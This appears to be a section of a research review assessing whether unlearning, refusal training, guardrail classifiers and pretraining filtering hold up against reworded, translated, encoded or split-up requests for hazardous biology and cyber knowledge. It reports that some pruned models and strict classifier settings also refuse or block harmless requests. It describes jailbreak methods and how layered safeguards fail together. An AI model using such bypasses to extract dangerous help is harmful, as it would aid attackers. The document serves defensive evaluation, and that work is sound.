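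In a test in *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 failed to decipher text when it wasn't told the cipher or the original language. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it consistently guessed that the language was English. This task is harder than decoding the usual jailbreak prompt, which explains its encoding or uses a well-known one.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Zhu and colleagues' measurements on later Claude models or on another company's leading models. The nearest figure comes from the security company Penligent, which writes that one automated jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "retained 83.0% CyberGym task performance". CyberGym measures how well a model handles tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. The 83% could be a score or a share of the model's normal score, and the jailbreak may not have used an encoding, so the figure is only a hint that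 small accuracy losses are not unique to Claude.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the capability lost to encoding when they argue that a leading model is safe. Their evidence supports this well for short factual questions, since Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% on WMDP biology. The objection that encoded answers are poor remains reasonable for small models, long tasks and many results from 2023 and 2024.

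When researchers test unlearning with encoded questions, they need the original model's score on the same encoded questions as a control, especially for small models, because encoding alone can lower accuracy. Suppose the original model scored 82% on plain biology questions and 55% on encoded ones, which was Haiku 4.5's average through the 28 jailbreaks, while the unlearned model scored 40% on the encoded ones. Comparing 40% with 82% would suggest that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge, but much of that gap would come from the encoding.

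## Experiments on safeguards built to withstand changes of form

Newer safeguards work better than older ones on reworded and translated questions, but most still leave the knowledge in the model, and nearly all the evidence comes from their developers. There is better reason to expect filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data to work on every form of a question, because the model never learns the answer.

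### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues found that unlearning transferred badly between question formats, so they proposed a method that targets the subject of a question regardless of its format. The method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes a model treat one person's name as if it were another's. When they redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, Llama-3-8B gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel.

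The method edits a single weight matrix $W$ in one of the model's early layers, where the model adds what it knows about a person to the activations for that person's name. The researchers first run five sentences containing "Stephen King" and average the input that reaches $W$ at the last token of the name. Call this average $k_f$ and the matrix's usual output for it $v_f$. The output they want instead is

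$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f),$$

where $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the layer's average activations for King and for Trump. They then change $W$ so that it turns $k_f$ into roughly $v_r$, and restrict the change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. One redirection takes 21 seconds. The four older methods in the comparison took between 2 and 40 minutes.

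The table shows how much ROCR reduced the probability of the correct answer on ORT, the researchers' test with four question formats.

| Format | Llama-3-8B, target people | Llama-3-8B, other people | Mistral-7B, target people | Mistral-7B, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71% | 3% | 59% | 7% |
| Fill in the blank | 60% | 8% | 45% | 6% |
| Multiple choice | 24% | 3% | 19% | 2% |
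| Character by character | 29% | 2% | 22% | 3% rise |

ROCR's clearest advantage is selectivity. On direct questions to Llama, rejection tuning cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% for the target people and 48% for everyone else, whereas ROCR cut it by 71% and 3%. ROCR's advantage is smaller when the question changes form. On multiple-choice questions to Llama, it cut the probability by 24%, compared with 20% for the best older method. The probability of the correct option fell from 71% to 54%. It would be about 25% for a model with no knowledge, so ROCR achieved a little over a third of the possible reduction.

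ROCR relies on the activation at the end of a name, so a question that describes King without naming him might not trigger the redirection. The sample questions in the paper all name the person. Facts about King stored in other layers should also survive an edit to one matrix, so the edit would suppress the knowledge rather than erase it. The targets were 200 famous people, whereas hazardous knowledge in biology is spread over many concepts and has no single name to redirect.

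### Unlearning an answer at the layer where it forms

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from an experiment on where in a model its answer forms. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another on all but 5% of them. The second copy, which they used as the ideal, predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the missing authors, mostly ordinary words anyone could guess from context. When they replaced its activation at one layer with the first copy's, it predicted all the tokens.

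The second copy's later layers had never learned these facts, so the transplanted activation must have carried the answer. Kim and colleagues concluded that a model forms an answer by some intermediate layer and that later layers only read it out. That layer varies widely between tokens, but methods such as RMU intervene at the same layer for the whole forget set.

TULIP uses the logit lens to find, for each token of a forbidden answer, the earliest layer from which that token stays the most probable. At this layer, it lowers

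$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\big(\phi(h),\, w_t\big)\right],$$

where $\phi(h)$ is the normalised activation and $w_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$ as its next word. When the cosine is zero, the activation no longer points towards the answer. A second term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to the original model's.

TOFU's main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a model never trained on the authors to be forgotten. A value near zero means the test can easily distinguish the two models. The table gives averages over three runs for Llama-3.1-8B after it had unlearned 5% of the authors. The LUNAR method redirects activations towards those that produce refusals.

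| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | Original questions, 8-bit weights | Original questions, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

TULIP's score hardly changed when the researchers used the reworded questions that come with TOFU. It fell much further when they compressed the weights to 4 bits, possibly because the change to the weights is so small that rounding removes it. These scores need some caution because they are p-values, which don't measure how much knowledge remains, and because they varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41 for LUNAR on the original questions. TULIP's advantage also depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B, when the model had to forget 10% of the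 authors, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR scored 0.37.

Kim and colleagues then used TULIP on hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, still 12 points above chance, and MMLU fell by six points. They argued that TULIP removes the underlying knowledge, because they had trained on documents and tested on multiple-choice questions. The effect did carry over to a new format, but so did RMU's, and RMU turned out to have only suppressed the knowledge.

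### Teaching the model what to say instead

Other researchers specify the reply that an unlearned model should give. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek reasoning model explain why each forget-set question is off limits and write a polite refusal. Their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), trains the target model to produce both the explanation and the refusal, while a second loss term makes the original text less probable. They hoped that a model that learned the reason for refusing would recognise the same subject in other wordings and languages.

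DeepSeek graded the replies from 0 to 10. On WMDP biology questions, the average score for relevance, refusal and helpfulness was 7.01 in English. It was 0.24 lower with the questions translated into Spanish, 0.47 lower in Russian, and 0.33 and 0.65 lower with two jailbreak prompts. The refusals were therefore fairly stable. But the score rewards good refusals, and a model can refuse well while still knowing the answer, so it is better evidence about refusal training than about unlearning.

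The same problem affects Liao and colleagues' example of an older method failing in translation. A model unlearned with NPO produced gibberish when they asked it a biology question in English. When they asked in Spanish, it produced a fluent story about a surgical patient that didn't answer the question. Only the fluency had returned, but they present this as the knowledge coming back.

Average scores also obscure some of the harm TRU does. After unlearning on biology, the model's average score for answers to general questions was 4.19, almost the same as the original model's 4.21. But readability had risen from 5.53 to 7.13, while specificity had fallen by 26% and logic by 21%.

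Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, also train a model towards a prepared refusal and away from the original answer, and they add a constraint on how the weights may change. Their method, NSRU, restricts the change to a weight matrix to

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A P^{\perp},$$

where training adjusts the two small matrices $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. The matrix $P^{\perp}$ deletes the directions that activations usually take on retain-set text. An input that uses only those directions passes through almost unaffected.

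NSRU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.6% to 27.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Accuracy on MMLU subjects close to the target, such as college biology and genetics, fell by one point. If these results hold up elsewhere, NSRU avoids most of the damage to nearby knowledge that RMU causes.

In a stress test, Ju and colleagues translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Biology accuracy stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%. Three kinds of jailbreak prompt raised accuracy to at most 26.6% in biology and 29.5% in cybersecurity.

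The translation result may not show that NSRU removed the knowledge. The biology scores differ by about three questions out of 1,273, or 0.2 percentage points, whereas independent guesses would typically vary by more than a full point. The highest score, 24.67%, also exactly matches what two other methods in the paper scored after destroying the model's general ability. The NSRU model may therefore have been giving nearly the same letter to every translated question, which would keep its score at chance whether or not it still had the knowledge. Two controls would settle the matter: the original model's accuracy on the same translations, and the NSRU model's accuracy on translated questions about harmless subjects.

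An experiment on TOFU shows why a good refusal is weak evidence of forgetting. Ju and colleagues left out the part of the training that pushes the model away from the original answer. The model's replies closely matched the prepared refusals, but it scored 0.83 on a measure of how much of the original answer can be extracted, compared with 0.96 before unlearning and zero with the full method.

### A multilingual gate outside the model

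A developer can also screen questions without changing the model's weights. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) built a gate that compares questions by meaning. An embedding model converts each forget-set question into a vector $e$, with similar meanings placed close together. The system groups these vectors into clusters, and a language model writes a short refusal rule for each cluster. The developer can then discard the original questions.

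When a user asks a question $x$, the system computes the distance to the nearest cluster centre $c$,

$$d(x) = 1 - \langle e(x), c \rangle.$$

If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the three closest rules and decides whether the question matches any of them. After the system had learned rules for all three WMDP subjects, it refused 5.0% of MMLU questions using embeddings alone, and adding the second step reduced this to 3.1%.

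Pan and Wang compared this gate with a simple guardrail classifier that they trained on Llama-3-8B's activations for English questions. The next table uses the largest TOFU split, in which 400 questions are forbidden and 3,600 are allowed. Each cell gives the share of forbidden questions refused, followed by the share of allowed questions refused.

| Form of the question | Guardrail classifier | ICCU |
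|---|---|---|
| English | 100%, 0% | 93%, 1% |
| Reworded English | 92%, 0% | 94%, 1% |
| Spanish | 72%, 1% | 94%, 1% |
| French | 49%, 0% | 94%, 2% |
| Italian | 17%, 0% | 94%, 1% |
| Portuguese | 12%, 0% | 93%, 1% |
| Russian | 11%, 0% | 95%, 5% |
| Chinese | 7%, 1% | 91%, 28% |

The classifier's perfect score in English came from testing it on its training questions. It handled new English wording but missed more than half of the forbidden questions in five of the six other languages. ICCU caught more than 90% in all of them. In Chinese, it did so partly by refusing over a quarter of the questions it should have allowed. Pan and Wang attribute these refusals to forbidden and allowed questions lying too close together in the embedding space.

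They credit the multilingual embedding model for the gate's stability. That is plausible, since the model was trained to place a sentence near its translations, but the two systems differ in other ways. Testing a classifier trained on the same embeddings would isolate the cause. The refusal rates also held steady with two well-known jailbreak prompts wrapped around the questions.

The principle of safety-capability parity applies to the gate, which can act only on meanings that its embedding model can represent. Pan and Wang tested it on different languages and wordings but not on encodings. They also state that the knowledge stays in the model's weights. A company that runs its own model might accept that, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the gate.

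### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Instead of recognising dangerous questions, a safeguard could disable the model's ability to produce dangerous answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tests this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. The researchers collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and scored each weight by

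$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model finds the harmful answer more probable. A strongly negative score means that deleting the weight should make the answer less probable. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. The reduction held when the researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It also held when they disabled the model's ability to refuse, though the model then often produced incoherent text. Deleting weights chosen using only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about other kinds, such as hate speech.

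This intervention acts on the answer, so the form of the question should matter less than it does for refusal training. The paper reports a similar pattern for its additional jailbreaks, which include Base64. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, so the Base64 test provides little evidence about the safeguard in that model.

The models kept their knowledge after pruning and could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. When the researchers tried the same technique on factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities. The pruned models also refused harmless requests more often, including some for financial advice.

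### The form of the training text

How hard a fact is to unlearn may depend on how the model learned it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models on facts about invented people and varied only the text that stated each fact. "Encoding" in their title refers to how the training text expresses a fact, not to a cipher.

The researchers stated some facts in the training data in one wording and others in three, for example "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry." They then applied two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and one that subtracts a weight change associated with the forget set. They tested knowledge with descriptions that had appeared in neither stage of training. They increased the strength of unlearning step by step and summarised the trade-off between forgetting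 and retaining as the area under a curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses the facts it should keep as fast as the facts it should forget.

Unlearning was harder when the forget-set facts had appeared in three wordings, and easier when only the other facts had appeared that way. Three wordings also mean more text about a fact, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Unlearning worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied text leads a model to store knowledge in a more organised way, which makes the knowledge easier to target.

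Mixing facts to forget with facts to keep in one passage had a larger effect. When a biography combined the two, the area was close to 0.5 in almost every case, so unlearning had practically failed. For facts learned separately, the area was generally around 0.6 or higher. Unlearning worked better when the whole passage was to be forgotten, or when each fact had its own sentence.

These experiments cover only facts learned in fine-tuning. If pretraining works the same way, hazardous knowledge is hard to remove, since a scientific paper can put a dangerous detail and a useful one in the same sentence. That would also help explain why Deeb and Roger found some invented birthdays easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A developer could make later unlearning easier by rewording and separating sensitive facts in fine-tuning data, but would have to guess which facts people will want removed.

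### Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining

Developers may be able to avoid the need for unlearning if they can identify dangerous text and remove it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

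They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This is a harder test than rewriting a prompt because the attacker supplies the missing subject matter. The result agrees with Glarou and Jaggi's finding that filtered models resist fine-tuning better than unlearned ones.

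The reason to expect filtering to withstand any rewriting of a prompt follows from Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. Let $Y$ be an answer that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T(x)$ any rewritten version of the question $x$. The model computes its reply from the weights and the prompt, with perhaps some random choice of words, so the reply cannot contain more information about $Y$ than they do:

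$$I(\text{reply};\, Y) \leq I\big(\theta,\, T(x);\, Y\big).$$

If the training data contained no trace of $Y$ and the prompt gives no hint of it, the right-hand side is zero for any $T$. Putting the question in an unfamiliar form doesn't defeat this protection, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard recognising the question.

The same inequality implies that the protection does not extend to information contained in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it. A model connected to the web may therefore need other safeguards, however well its developer filtered the training data.

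The remaining data may also be informative about $Y$. Much of science is not arbitrary in the way a year of birth is, so a capable model may work out a filtered result from general principles. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion weights test this only weakly, because the leading models of late 2026 reason far better. Filtering is probably most durable for arbitrary details and least durable for conclusions that follow from well-known facts.

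Filters that look for hazardous documents in training data may also miss content because of its form, such as a document that is in another language or uses unusual terms. Recognising the same content in a different form is easier in training data than in users' prompts, because the developer can take time over each document and nobody is revising the text in response to the filter's decisions. However, a few missed documents could still teach the model something.

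A stricter filter misses less dangerous text but also discards more useful text. Tests that find no damage to unrelated abilities don't establish how much a filtered model loses on neighbouring subjects, such as vaccine research, where a legitimate user would notice. The developer also has to choose which subjects to filter before training, and filtering out a danger recognised later requires training the model again. Despite these drawbacks, some developers now filter the pretraining data of models they release.

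### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation is meant to achieve a similar result without filtering all of the pretraining data. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a model that had already undergone unlearning as the teacher.

The first experiment tested an idealised form of unlearning, in which a model that had the unwanted knowledge was trained to imitate one that had never had it. The trained model came to behave like the one it imitated, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, so matching behaviour did not show that the knowledge was gone.

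A randomly initialised student trained instead on an unlearned model's outputs learned the behaviour and resisted this kind of recovery much better. The imitating model keeps most of its old weights, while the new student has only what the teacher's outputs convey. If the teacher has merely suppressed a fact and none of its outputs during distillation reveal it, the student cannot learn it. The teacher's sensitivity to how a question is put then matters only if the distillation data include a form of question that brings the fact out.

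Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of compute. A variant called UNDO reduces this by adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the copy by distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but increases the compute needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining required and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

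Those figures come from small experiments on synthetic language and arithmetic tasks. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but that does not show that it matched a filtered model there. Even 60% of the cost of retraining a leading model would be a very large sum.

### Testing by people other than the inventors

Comparisons between these methods are hard to trust because researchers usually run the competing methods themselves. The table shows three results for RMU on the same base model, Zephyr-7B, with accuracy before and after unlearning.

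| Who ran RMU | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, who invented it | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | 64.7% → 45.2% | 58.9% → 51.2% |
| Ju and colleagues | 63.6% → 24.7% | 57.7% → 23.0% |

In Ju and colleagues' run, RMU left the model unable to answer general questions, while in Kim and colleagues' run, half of the model's above-chance biology knowledge remained. Differences in settings could explain both results without bad faith, since a method's inventors know best how to tune it. TRU's inventors reported almost no loss of general quality, but in Ju and colleagues' run on biology, the MMLU score fell to 28.0%.

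The robustness tests are also short and fixed. Ju and colleagues used three translations and three jailbreak prompts, Liao and colleagues used two of each, and Ye and colleagues used only ordinary questions in four formats. A method can pass such tests because it handles changes of form in general or because the tests happen to miss its weak point.

In an independent adaptive test, people with no stake in the method would know how it works and revise their prompts after each failure. Adapting an attack can change the result considerably. RMU looked robust against standard attacks until Łucki and colleagues adapted one to unlearning. The testers should set the number of attempts in advance and report both failures and successes.

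The experiments would also need to include tests of the same prompts on the original model and on one that never learned the facts, and tests of the safeguarded model on harmless questions in the same forms. Without the harmless questions, a model that has stopped responding to Russian or Base64 will pass every test of forgetting in that language or encoding.

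## Evidence from deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI leave dangerous knowledge in the weights of their leading models. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter conversations with separate classifiers. A rewritten request has to get past both safeguards, so experiments on a model alone can't show how often such requests would succeed against the deployed system.

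### Which safeguards released models have

In November 2024, Doshi and Stickland knew of no deployed system that used the unlearning methods they had tested. Two September 2026 system cards (developers' reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests) contain no evidence that this has changed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted individuals and organisations can use directly. The two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. With those safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on a stripped-down copy of part of the Firefox browser with known flaws. When Fable's classifiers flag a request of this kind, the system usually passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's weights must still contain everything that lets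 Mythos write exploits, so the safeguards suppress this knowledge without removing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% in a configuration for vetted security professionals.

These access programmes suggest a commercial reason not to use unlearning. Biologists and security staff pay for the same knowledge that the companies want to keep from attackers, and a company that removed it from its model's weights would need a second model to serve these customers.

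Anthropic and OpenAI disclose little in the cards about how they filter pretraining data. Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering methods such as removing duplicates, and OpenAI mentions reducing personal information, but neither company says there whether it removed hazardous science. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so if the company did remove hazardous science, a lot remained.

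The classifiers work in stages because running a large model on every message would be expensive. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a probe that reads Fable's activations in every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Its second stage, a language model trained to apply a written policy, blocks high-risk replies. In riskier settings, a classifier that reads activations can also pause a reply partway through while another check runs.

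Both companies also have safeguards that work over a longer period. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists offline detection and disruption of threats alongside refusals and classifiers, and the company can restrict or ban accounts. Anthropic combines its classifiers with offline monitoring and access controls.

### Why several layers change the question

Suppose a request has to get past $n$ safeguards, and let $F_i$ be the event that safeguard $i$ misses it. The chance that all of them miss it is

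$$P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \cdots \times P(F_n \mid F_1, \dots, F_{n-1}).$$

The strength of a layered system depends heavily on whether its layers fail on the same inputs. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of requests would together let through only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same requests.

Changing a prompt's form could cause a model's refusal training and its classifier to fail together. For example, an unfamiliar language might be missing from the training data for both. OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

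Reading a model's activations may also help, because a model has to work out the subject of a rewritten question to answer it, and its activations may reveal that subject even if the text does not. In three small models, activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones even in languages where refusals often failed. This is encouraging for detecting translated requests, but the system cards do not give separate results for their probes on translated or encoded text.

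Bans on accounts limit the advantage of making many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 2% chance of getting the account closed. Without closures, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. With them, the probability that a success comes before the account is closed is only

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 2} \approx 5\%.$$

Success rates from experiments that allowed thousands of attempts on a model alone don't carry over directly to a monitored service, although an attacker who can easily open new accounts regains much of the advantage of repeated attempts.

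A developer can also make a classifier stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A disguised request then has to look clearly safe to get through, but the stricter setting also inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology conversations passed to a weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that the earlier setting had caught many ordinary questions.

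### How well guardrail classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts

Outsiders can't freely test the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, but other companies publish similar ones, called guardrail models. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

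These two figures are not directly comparable because the public set had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set had 135 and 10. A guardrail that approved almost everything would score much better on the public set. The published totals allow a comparison of the harmful prompts alone, but only as ranges, because Young does not report how each guardrail classified the 10 new harmless prompts.

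| Guardrail model | Accuracy on all prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |
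| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |

The three best guardrails caught a far smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and a similar share in the new one.

Young suggests that some guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, though the data don't establish this. The new prompts also stated their purpose less openly, which makes them harder to classify. One sample includes a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which a guardrail could reasonably allow. Some of the prompts counted as missed may therefore reflect disagreement over what guardrails should block.

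Two of the guardrails also failed by answering the prompt at length instead of classifying it. One did this in 11% of its responses and the other in 14%. Both are language models, which apparently makes this kind of failure possible.

The test shows that guardrails can depend on familiar examples, but it used only English prompts and did not examine encodings separately, so it gives no success rate for translation or ciphers. The evidence on OpenAI's classifiers has a similar gap. The second stage of Astra's monitoring resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI has released publicly. OpenAI tested that model on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, but warned that the results do not directly measure how well it classifies content.

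### What developers report about translated and encoded requests

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests run without its classifiers, to measure the model's own behaviour. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model), and to 99.53% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website.

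Each figure combines all seven languages, so it could conceal a weak one. If every language had the same number of prompts and all the failures on the website version were in one language, the rate for that language would be

$$100\% - 7 \times 0.47\% \approx 96.7\%.$$

Even in this worst case, refusals would be fairly reliable. The same calculation gives 63% for the version without instructions, so that average is much weaker evidence about any single language. The seven languages include none of the four low-resource languages in which Yong and colleagues found the largest effects in 2023.

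As a control, Anthropic also tested sensitive but acceptable requests in the same languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of these without a system prompt and 0.34% with the website's instructions. Its high score on harmful requests therefore does not come from refusing everything in a foreign language, whereas some small models scored well on encoded text by refusing it indiscriminately.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests use prompts written by automated attackers. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused, again without classifiers.

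| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement looks larger than it would on a neutral set of prompts, because OpenAI had told the attackers to jailbreak its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data, so the results are some evidence that Astra learned more than a list of known attacks. But the card does not break the results down by technique or mention whether any of the prompts were encoded or translated.

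In a second test, attackers hold longer conversations and adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, so its success rate is one minus the any-attempt rate. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards, included many ciphers, but Anthropic's card gives no separate success rate for them. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that ciphers can still weaken the safeguards of some recent commercial models.

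The independent evaluation *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) gives seven models, including one from Google, separate rankings on standard safety tests, established jailbreaks and multilingual prompts. It tests a wide range of risks rather than a large number of prompts, so it is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often one transformation works.

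### Outside testers and the effort a jailbreak takes

Expert staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) design jailbreaks for each system they test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) stated that these testers had found weaknesses in every system they had examined. But the effort required had risen sharply for the best-protected models, at least for some kinds of malicious request. It increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

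The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, rose from minutes to several hours. The increase would deter a casual user, but a well-funded group could easily put in several hours of skilled work. The comparison also covers only two models, and AISI found that protection varied between companies.

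Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Companies also hire testers before releasing a model. For Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tasks and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible partial successes. In ten of these, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, a tactic Glukhov and colleagues had warned about. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same on their own.

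The company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get Fable 5.1 to answer 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under test. The attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, which ordinary users can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

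Those criteria are demanding. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak gives access to behaviour its policies forbid, and then how much of the model's ability survives. The second check makes sense because a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers is little use to an attacker. But a model with "no jailbreaks" by these criteria may still have given forbidden replies to some prompts.

Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but there could still be many less severe ones.

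The definition of a jailbreak has already caused a public dispute. After a well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Anthropic holds that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Under the criteria used in most of the academic studies of refusal training, any substantial harmful answer would count as a jailbreak.

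Results can also depend on who chooses the questions. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, even without its classifiers. When the outside evaluator SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place, it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations used different requests and may disagree about what is dangerous, and SecureBio has noted that the risk of non-refusal replies can vary a lot. Astra also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol.

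Bug bounties, which invite outsiders to report flaws, could widen this testing beyond a few chosen companies. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published how many submissions it has received or how many worked. A count of successes would mean little without knowing how many people tried and for how long.

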